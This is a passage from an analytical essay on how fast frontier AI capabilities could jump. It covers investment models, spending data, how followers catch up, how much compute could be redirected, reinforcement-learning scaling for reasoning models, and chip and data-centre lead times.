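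I/K = (q^(1/(χ − 1)) − 1)/φ

When χ is 2, the formula is the same as before. When χ is 3 and φ is still 2, a rise in q to 4 lifts the installation rate to 50% of the stock a year instead of 150%. Steeper adjustment costs make the ramp much gentler, even if investors value AI just as highly.

GATE cannot show whether a jump will happen, because two of its assumptions rule one out. In the model, developers add compute to the largest training run continuously, as if training never stopped, and the share of tasks that AI can do rises smoothly with compute. The model is useful for estimating how steep a ramp could be, and the ramp it produces is extremely steep.

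Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in GATE was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. That is more than 50 times what the five big technology companies in Epoch AI's count spent on capital projects that year. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their tasks would capture much of that value, so the model's planner invests heavily to get it sooner.

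Potlogea and Ho tried to lower their model's estimate of the best level of AI investment. They first assumed that firms capture only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the estimate. Then they added uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks, and the estimate fell to about 15% of world output, or some $16 trillion. They don't take the model's short-term forecasts literally, and call its prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

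Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why investors spend so much less. Investors may expect new regulation or high taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will soon do physical work. They may follow the crowd or assume that the future will resemble the past. Or GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Only following the crowd and assuming continuity would mean that investors are late to recognize AI's value. If taxes, rules or slow robotics explain the gap, investors have already judged that value correctly, and no late recognition will follow. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which explanation matters most, though they think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

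Epoch AI's later essay on investment in steps calls the $25 trillion result dubious and notes that GATE does not explicitly model the time it takes to build data centres and chip factories. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called GATE an impressive achievement but found its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and poorly explained. These assumptions matter a lot here because they largely determine how fast the stock of compute can grow. Golub also criticized the model for leaving out possible harm from AI research, such as a loss of control over weapons. If that harm is large, the best level of investment for society could be much lower than GATE's figure, although private investors might ignore the harm and spend that much anyway.

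A technical limit may also cap the largest training run, however much money is available. Chips in a very large cluster lose time waiting for data from one another. *GATE* cites an estimate that this could severely limit training somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, or 20 to 20,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run. The low end of that range would leave room for only one more full tenfold increase.

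### What actual spending implies

GATE uses what AI might be worth to calculate how much investors should spend. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead use what companies are spending to calculate how much more productive AI must have become for that spending to make sense. Their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper has not been peer reviewed.

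Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, using fiscal years for Microsoft and Oracle. The total was about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. It is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, and they estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, which would bring spending from 2024 through 2027 to $2,452 billion.

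The calculation takes only a few steps. Before the surge, the companies spent $155 billion a year. If that was just enough to replace equipment that loses 25% of its value each year, they had $620 billion of it. In the model, firms want an amount of equipment proportional to AI's productivity, so if productivity rises by a factor m, they want m times as much equipment. They pay once for the expansion and then replace 25% of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Total spending over the four years, including replacement in the first, is therefore

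620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = 2,452

which gives m ≈ 2.7. Companies are spending as if AI had become 2.7 times more productive.

Wachter and Wachter estimate that this alone would add about 5% to American GDP by 2030. They then assume a 50% chance of another productivity boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more boom would bring the total gain to about 20% of GDP, and two would bring it to 58%. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty. Only the 5% comes from the spending data, and three quarters of that spending is forecast or estimated rather than money companies had spent by the end of 2025.

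The estimate also assumes that companies are right on average. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were when telecoms companies laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Companies may also be building too much in total if each is spending to win a market that only one can dominate. But cautious managers may be spending too little. The figures vary widely by company. Amazon's spending implies that AI has become about twice as productive, and Oracle's implies that it has become about six times as productive.

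The data also conflict with the simple model of adjustment costs. If investors recognized AI's value all at once, q should be highest at the start, so investment should jump and then fall as capacity catches up. Instead, spending has risen every year since 2023, by 51%, 69% and a forecast 98%. Wachter and Wachter think economists need a better model of industries where long manufacturing times and power supply matter so much. Alternatively, investors may have recognized AI's value gradually, raising their estimate each year. Either way, companies' spending less than doubled in a typical year, which looks much more like a ramp than a single buyer placing a hundredfold order.

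Spending can also fall after a ramp. If no further boom follows the first one, AI investment in the model settles at about $441 billion a year after 2030, well below the 2026 forecast. At a loss of 25% a year, half the equipment that companies bought during the surge would be gone in less than two and a half years unless they replaced it.

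## The case for more competitors and wider use instead of a higher frontier

Suppose a company that recognizes AI's value late has a tenth of the leader's compute, then raises enough money to match the leader's compute. Its spending rises tenfold, customers gain a second supplier and prices probably fall, but the frontier does not move. Because newcomers start behind, late investment may mostly buy capabilities that the leaders already have.

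### Why following costs less than leading

A leading developer uses most of its compute on experiments to find out what works, and a follower can skip many of the ones that failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how methods spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change employers. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because competitors then work harder to reproduce it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, with little public information. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less compute.

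Waiting also saves money because, at the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, a developer who repeats last year's result needs only about a third of the compute. Customers benefit from the same trend. The price per token (a word or part of a word) for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

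A follower can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training on its outputs and takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output.

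Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller than the one it learns from. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model of nearly the same size scored 62.1%, and one about 25 times smaller than R1 scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers care about and worse elsewhere. Leaders can also keep their best models private so that followers can't distill from them. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

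The formula for sizing a jump in years also gives a follower's approximate lag under such a handicap. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a follower with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute is about ten months behind (log 10 ÷ log 15 = 0.85 years). If distillation triples the follower's effective compute, the lag falls to about five months.

The measured lag is in this range. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with the lag varying between 4 and 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The calculation may match the measured lag partly by luck, because it assumes that followers know the leader's methods immediately. Even if they did, they would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

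The formula also implies that a follower whose compute grows fivefold a year, as fast as the leader's, stays the same number of months behind, even if its spending rises enormously.

### Three companies that tried to catch up

xAI, DeepSeek and Meta have all tried to catch up, with very different resources. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores as of 1 September 2026. It gives each model's distance from the best model available on its release date, and the time since a leading model first scored at least as high. At the frontier's recent pace, seven points are worth about half a year.

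| Developer | Model | Release | Points behind the leader | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 5.6 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 9.4 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 6.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | 9.6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | 12.5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 7.3 | 6 |
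| Meta | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 7.3 | 6 |

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, and the company built data centres unusually fast. Its Grok 4 is the best test of whether a latecomer can raise the frontier by spending more. By Epoch AI's estimates, the model's training run was the largest known and used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5's. Yet Grok 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3-pro, the leader at the time, and GPT-5 beat it by three points a month later. Both compute estimates are speculative, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. If the estimates are roughly right, a latecomer can use far more compute than the leader on a training run and still only match it.

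DeepSeek came almost as close with far less compute. V3 was nearly ten points behind because OpenAI had released o1 nine days earlier, but R1 closed most of that gap in less than four weeks. R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher.

DeepSeek then lost ground to the frontier. V4-Pro, released 15 months after R1, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 2.4 times as much as R1. If DeepSeek's compute had grown fivefold a year, as the frontier's did, it would have risen more than sevenfold in that time. V4-Pro came out a day after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 12.5 points lower. The August update recovered about five of those points.

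Meta started close to the frontier with Llama 3.1 but fell behind with Llama 4. It then hired heavily and returned a year later with Muse Spark. Over that year, Meta's best score rose by 19.5 points and the frontier by 13.9, so it closed about half the gap. In the next four months, Meta gained 2.6 points and the frontier 3.9. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the difference in those four months could be noise, but Meta did not keep closing the gap at the earlier pace.

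By August 2026 the newest models from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were within a point of one another and six to seven points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They were this close even though Meta and xAI have far more money than DeepSeek, which fits the view that a company that spends heavily late can join the followers more easily than it can take the lead. But both xAI and DeepSeek were closer to the top in August than in April, and one more good release could put either in front.

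### How long leaders stay in front

None of the three has ever led the ECI. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has come close. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, and a typical model has kept it for about seven weeks. The article attributes the shorter leads to much fiercer competition.

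The companies at the top have changed much less than the models. All the leaders on Epoch AI's list come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so no new competitor has yet taken the lead. In eight of the 17 changes of lead, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between the release of Claude 3 Opus and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Open-weight models have not drawn closer on average either. Epoch AI estimates that they lagged the leading models by four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its researchers found the most recent leading model that was not clearly better than the best open-weight model, meaning that the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of comparisons between resampled scores. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the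 lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder for public tests and leading developers do not always release their best systems. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The measured gap also depends on the index. In *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines many tests. By the method used in the table above, its ECI score puts the model about seven months behind.

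Models that are close on a general index can also be far apart in a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. Kimi K3 was about five ECI points behind the leader. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

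As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, these figures all look backwards. They measure the time since the frontier was where the follower is now, and the follower may need more or less time than that to reach today's frontier. Late investment can shorten the lag, but the follower is still four or five months behind.

Many governments have even less chance of leading. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, which gave other governments a new reason to want AI of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that countries without a leading developer can realistically run models on their own computers and control how people use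 them, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. The cost of training a leading model grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. If most governments recognize AI's value late, their money will therefore mainly pay for wider use. Late spending by the American or Chinese government could instead add to the budgets of companies at or near the frontier.

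### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson separates *capabilities takeoff*, how fast AI's abilities improve around human level, from *impact takeoff*, how fast its effects on the economy or another domain grow. He guesses that the improvement in abilities will take three years and that deployment will take ten if AI stays aligned. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an AI counts as able to do 20% of tasks if firms could readily use it for them, even if no firm does.

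Firms may be slow to adopt AI because it is awkward to automate a fifth of a job. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms have arranged the work around one person who knows all of it. They usually take decades to reorganize. Investors who recognize AI's value late can speed this up by paying for customer service systems, staff training and cheaper access to existing models, but this spending doesn't improve the best model.

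Use can also lag so far behind capability that it later jumps. If a developer thinks its AI could soon speed up AI research, it may prefer to use the system internally instead of selling it. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when some system becomes able to disempower humanity, though he says this number is especially shaky. Developers might then release very capable systems all at once, and those systems might help firms get past the obstacles that slowed earlier ones. He expects little delay in AI research, where there is less regulation and developers gain directly from using their own systems.

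Current adoption is wide but uneven. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, published in April 2026, in which half of employed AI users used it for work. The share of all workers must be lower, since some do not use AI. The survey also counts people instead of firms, so a worker who asks a chatbot to improve an email can count as using AI for work even if their employer has not reorganized its business.

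R1 shows how a capability can spread before it becomes useful. R1 was only about a month behind the leader, but *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but the paper contrasts R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from 2026 that can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $65 billion. If the paper is right, the economic effect of open-weight models came about a year and a half after R1's apparent breakthrough.

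### Whether rivalry raises the frontier

More competitors can push the leader forward. A company has less room to wait when its rivals are a few months behind and could take its customers than when they are a year behind. OpenAI beat its own best ECI score three times in 11 weeks between February and April 2026, whereas nothing beat GPT-4 for about a year. This fits the idea that rivalry makes developers release models sooner, but it doesn't show that the models improve faster overall, since a developer can split the same progress into more releases.

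Followers also contribute ideas. DeepSeek published new methods that make models cheaper to train and run, and larger companies can use them with far more compute. When a latecomer publishes its research, some of its spending helps the leader. Epoch AI notes, however, that the most important recent advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which already had the most compute.

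Newcomers also increase demand for chips, which gives chipmakers a reason to build more factories. Those factories would eventually allow larger training runs for everyone. Until they open, newcomers and leaders have to share the existing supply, and Woodward and Rogoyski already describe shortages of AI chips and memory.

Dividing a fixed supply of chips among more developers delays the frontier. Suppose four developers share the available chips equally and four more arrive with the same amount of money. Each developer's largest run is now half the size. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this causes a one-time delay of log 2 ÷ log 15 = 0.26 years, or about three months. If competition made progress 25% faster, the frontier would make up the delay in about a year and be ahead after that.

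The loss could be larger, because developers spend most of their compute on experiments and rivals who keep results secret will repeat one another's work. It could be smaller if the newcomers try approaches that the leaders dismissed. The estimate depends most on the assumption that newcomers take their chips from the leaders. If they instead outbid web companies and video game players for chips, the leaders' training runs need not shrink.

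## How much compute could be redirected at once today

Web companies, cloud customers and smaller AI developers still use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) together used less than half of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. A developer that suddenly wanted to train a much larger model could try to take chips from other users or from its own products.

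### The room above the largest known run

room to scale = (installed AI compute × utilisation × run length × share one actor can command) ÷ largest known training run

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of AI compute were running worldwide on 31 March 2026. The unit compares chips by how many 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) they can do a second. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100e. One H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these operations a second.

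*Utilisation*, the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, is usually 30–40% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* If a run lasts four months, as in Davidson's estimates, one H100e at 30% utilisation performs about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Three months at 40% gives the same total. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

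The table applies the formula to several groups of chips. The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100e of compute at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

| Chips used for four months | Million H100e | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's compute | 0.87 | 5 × 10^27 | 11 |
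| All of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre | 1.5 | 9 × 10^27 | 19 |
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1.74 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 22 |
| 10% of the world's running AI chips | 2.0 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 25 |
| All the AI chips Google owned and had running at the end of 2025 | 4 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 50 |
| 30% of the world's running AI chips | 6.1 | 3.8 × 10^28 | 76 |
| All of the world's running AI chips | 20.2 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 250 |

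Redirecting all of OpenAI's chips, or a tenth of the world's AI chips, would allow a training run 20 to 25 times the size of Grok 4's, an increase of about 1.3 to 1.4 orders of magnitude. The two amounts are similar because OpenAI uses roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute.

Davidson estimated 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of room in 2022, assuming that a developer could use 30% of the world's chips for four months at full speed. On the same assumptions, today's room is about 250-fold (2.4 orders of magnitude), or 76-fold (1.9 orders) at 30% utilisation. Adding the gaming and phone chips that Davidson also counted would hardly change today's result. At full speed, the AI chips running in March 2026 could perform about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP in a year, six times his highest total for all the world's processors in 2022. The true ratio may be smaller, because Epoch AI's measure uses low-precision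 arithmetic.

A training run on a tenth of the world's running AI chips would be 25 times the size of Grok 4's but only about five times above trend, because training runs are growing anyway. A four-month run that started on 31 March 2026 would have finished about a year after Grok 4's release, and on the old trend the largest run would have grown fivefold by then. A fivefold lead over trend equals one year of growth in compute, or about seven months of progress if algorithms also improve threefold a year. A run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would need 8 million H100e, which is 40% of the world's running AI chips.

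The largest uncertainty is whether Grok 4's training run is still the biggest. Developers have published no training figures for their closed 2026 models, and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models from early 2025 onwards. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud each took about 10^27 FLOP to train. That estimate assumes 200,000 H100s, or a similar cluster of Amazon's chips, running for three months at 40% utilisation. If it is right, every multiple in the table falls by half.

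The precision of the arithmetic matters about as much. An H100 runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so the multiples would halve again if developers train in 16-bit. Grok 4 provides a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's first Colossus data centre had 200,000 H100e in February 2025. Four months on those chips at 30% utilisation would give 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic and about 6 × 10^26 in 16-bit. The 16-bit figure is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, although the run may instead have used 8-bit arithmetic for less than four months.

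However, the stock of chips has grown since March. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article about Epoch AI's data, reports that the peak computing power of all AI chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. From about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, that gives about 31 million. Data-centre companies usually install new chips within three months, so most of these are probably running now. A tenth of the 31 million could support a run 39 times the size of Grok 4's. Given all three uncertainties, a tenth of the world's chips would allow a run 6 to 39 times the size of Grok 4's.

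### What keeps chips from being redirected

A well-funded actor could probably afford to rent a tenth of the world's AI chips for four months. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price for an H100 in 2025, that would cost about $12 billion. By comparison, OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

But nobody can rent two million H100e at short notice. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies often let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months. That is enough for a training run of roughly 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's. Chips are also scarce. Rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and an order for a tenth of the world's supply would raise them much further.

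Large customers sign contracts that last for years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute this way. These contracts protect developers that signed early, while a latecomer has to wait for a contract to end or pay someone to give up chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone is equal to about a quarter of the compute that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and in four months it could support a training run nearly four times the size of Grok 4's. It holds only 1.5% of the world's running AI compute, so a buyer would need almost seven clusters of that size to get a tenth.

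A developer can also take chips from its own customers, but those customers pay for much of its research. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products, which have around one billion users. If it kept those products running, it could use at most the other half for a large training run, and it would have to stop its experiments. Google has a similar problem, since about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business and some of the rest runs search, advertising and other products.

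Meta shows how far a company can shift chips internally. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought it split its AI chips about equally between frontier AI and recommending posts and adverts. Mark Zuckerberg then made frontier AI a priority and promised Meta's new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". By Epoch AI's central estimate, the laboratory had about 1 million H100e at the end of the year, compared with 2.3 million that Meta owned. Some of Meta's own chips were not yet running, and the laboratory may also have used rented ones. Still, Meta seems to have kept a large share for its main business even after it decided to catch up.

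There is no large stock of idle chips to use instead. Epoch AI reports that major AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their maximum power draw, and attributes the rest to idle time and maintenance.

No company owns enough AI compute to reach Davidson's 30%. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter. A developer that wanted 30% would need help from at least one rival, or from a government that could order companies to cooperate.

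Governments also face limits on how much compute they could redirect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, enough for a run 35 times the size of Grok 4's. Some of those chips are abroad, where the Chinese government could not simply seize them, and ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an American national project could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. All the AI chips running in the world in March 2026 could not have completed that training run in four months, so such a project would need new chips as well as existing ones.

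A large training run needs chips that can work together. Each chip computes part of each update to the model, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results. Links inside a data centre carry this traffic far more easily than links between distant sites, so developers have increased training compute mainly by building larger clusters, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes.

The world's chips are spread over many places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites that together hold about 44% of global AI compute, an average of about 0.5% each. An average site could train a model only slightly larger than Grok 4 in four months, and it would take 20 such sites to reach a tenth of the world's compute. xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100e, could by itself support a run 19 times the size of Grok 4's, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the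 site too. Google and Amazon each have their own chips, and most other companies use Nvidia's, so a developer who combined sites with different chips would have to adapt its software.

Despite these obstacles, the largest developers can still gradually take a larger share of the supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute. If their compute kept growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then, few other chips would be left for a latecomer to buy or a government to redirect.

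### Reasoning models and a neglected training method

Developers can also redirect compute from one training method to another. The clearest recent case is *reinforcement learning*, which has a model try tasks and uses feedback on the results to make successful attempts more likely. Developers had used it on language models for years, but only in small amounts. In 2024 they began using it to train models to reason.

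A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, which its developer trains on a huge amount of text in a stage called *pre-training*. The developer then gives the model difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition maths or programming tasks. The model writes long chains of reasoning, and training strengthens the habits that lead to correct answers. The work after pre-training is called *post-training*.

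Training models to reason took little compute at first. DeepSeek's R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. This cost about $1 million and took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Reasoning training used less than 1% of the base model's compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models had also learned from examples written by other reasoning models, which may explain why they needed so little.

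OpenAI increased the compute used for reasoning training about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. If a developer repeated that every four months, its compute for reasoning training would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reasoning training was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions.

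No one had to build new data centres for the first few increases in reinforcement learning compute, because the starting point was so small. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), gives an example in which reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10% as much for o3. The table continues his example, with pre-training compute set at 1.

| Compute for reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
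|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 9% to the total, the second less than doubles it, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase requires almost ten times as many chips or a run almost ten times as long, and growth slows to the pace at which developers can enlarge their biggest runs. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. That would put xAI in the third row of the table ten months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model.

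Ord argues that the gains also take a lot of compute. On OpenAI's charts for AIME, a maths competition, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In October 2025 he concluded that one more tenfold step beyond GPT-5 might be the last cheap one. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from a few OpenAI charts with the numbers removed from one axis. The best models have kept improving since he wrote that.

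Unlike reinforcement learning, which a developer does once, longer thinking uses extra compute every time someone uses the model, leaving fewer chips for other customers. New hardware has made longer thinking more efficient, however. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for peak speed. The 4.6-fold figure is an estimate from chip specifications, and in one test Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about half the predicted speed. Because reinforcement learning also involves running the model many times, it probably benefits from the same improvement, and H100e may understate how much reinforcement learning developers can now do.

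### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Reinforcement learning let OpenAI make a better model with a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to *Transformer*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone to keep up the compute growth of earlier GPT releases.

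In Epoch AI's illustration with round numbers, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, a developer using the new reasoning methods could match its performance with about $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that depends on the test used, and it applies only to the final run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, partly because the new methods required many experiments.

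OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken longer because experiments on large models are slow and the company did not have enough good training problems. It was also under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. It therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025.

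This is evidence against the idea that redirected chips would go straight into one enormous run. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so it had far more chips than its best model needed. It used them for experiments and for serving customers because a larger final run was not the quickest way to a better product. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing much faster.

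Slack can build up in this way even when companies recognize AI's value. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use the slack once it learned to scale up post-training, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a figure that would test this prediction.

### Whether reasoning models were a jump

The rise of reasoning models resembles the case where one insight unlocks a reserve of chips. A method that had used about 1% of a training run turned out to be very useful, and developers had the chips to use 100 times more of it. OpenAI's o1 was far ahead of its earlier GPT-4o on tests of science and competition maths. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain mainly to the new method, not a much larger training run.

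This looked like a jump on those tests to outsiders, but OpenAI saw a smoother rise. Its charts show accuracy on AIME climbing from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. The first thousandfold increase happened during the training of o1, so the public saw it as one new model. After that, o3 and GPT-5 arrived within a year, each better than the last.

Training compute did not jump, and progress on broad measures of capability sped up but still passed through intermediate levels. The episode was therefore a steep rise that began with a jump on a few tests. Late recognition by investors had little to do with it, because OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and the first steps cost very little.

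Developers had enough chips to raise reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold at once, but they did it in stages over many months. They had to find suitable problems, build environments in which models could practise, and run experiments to learn which methods worked. Epoch AI suggests that building those environments may have limited growth to about tenfold every four months. A latecomer with a tenth of the world's chips would have to do the same work before it could use them all well.

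## How fast chips, data centres and power can grow

A developer that needs more compute than it can take from other users has to buy new chips and find a place to run them. TSMC makes the processors, other companies make the memory, a builder puts up the data centre, and a utility or an on-site power plant supplies the electricity. The developer can sign contracts with all of them within weeks, but each supplier has its own *lead time*, the time between deciding to build capacity and having it ready to use.

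### From the order to a working cluster

If TSMC has room on its production lines, an order for tens of thousands of Nvidia chips takes about half a year to arrive, according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. When the lines are full, TSMC has to add machines or build a new plant. Upgrading an existing plant takes about two years. The Dutch company ASML, which makes most of the machines, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them, and engineers then have to install them and learn to make chips with few defects.

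A new plant takes longer. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, quotes C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, as saying a plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Wei said in July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), that a plant using a new generation of technology takes five to seven years, including development.

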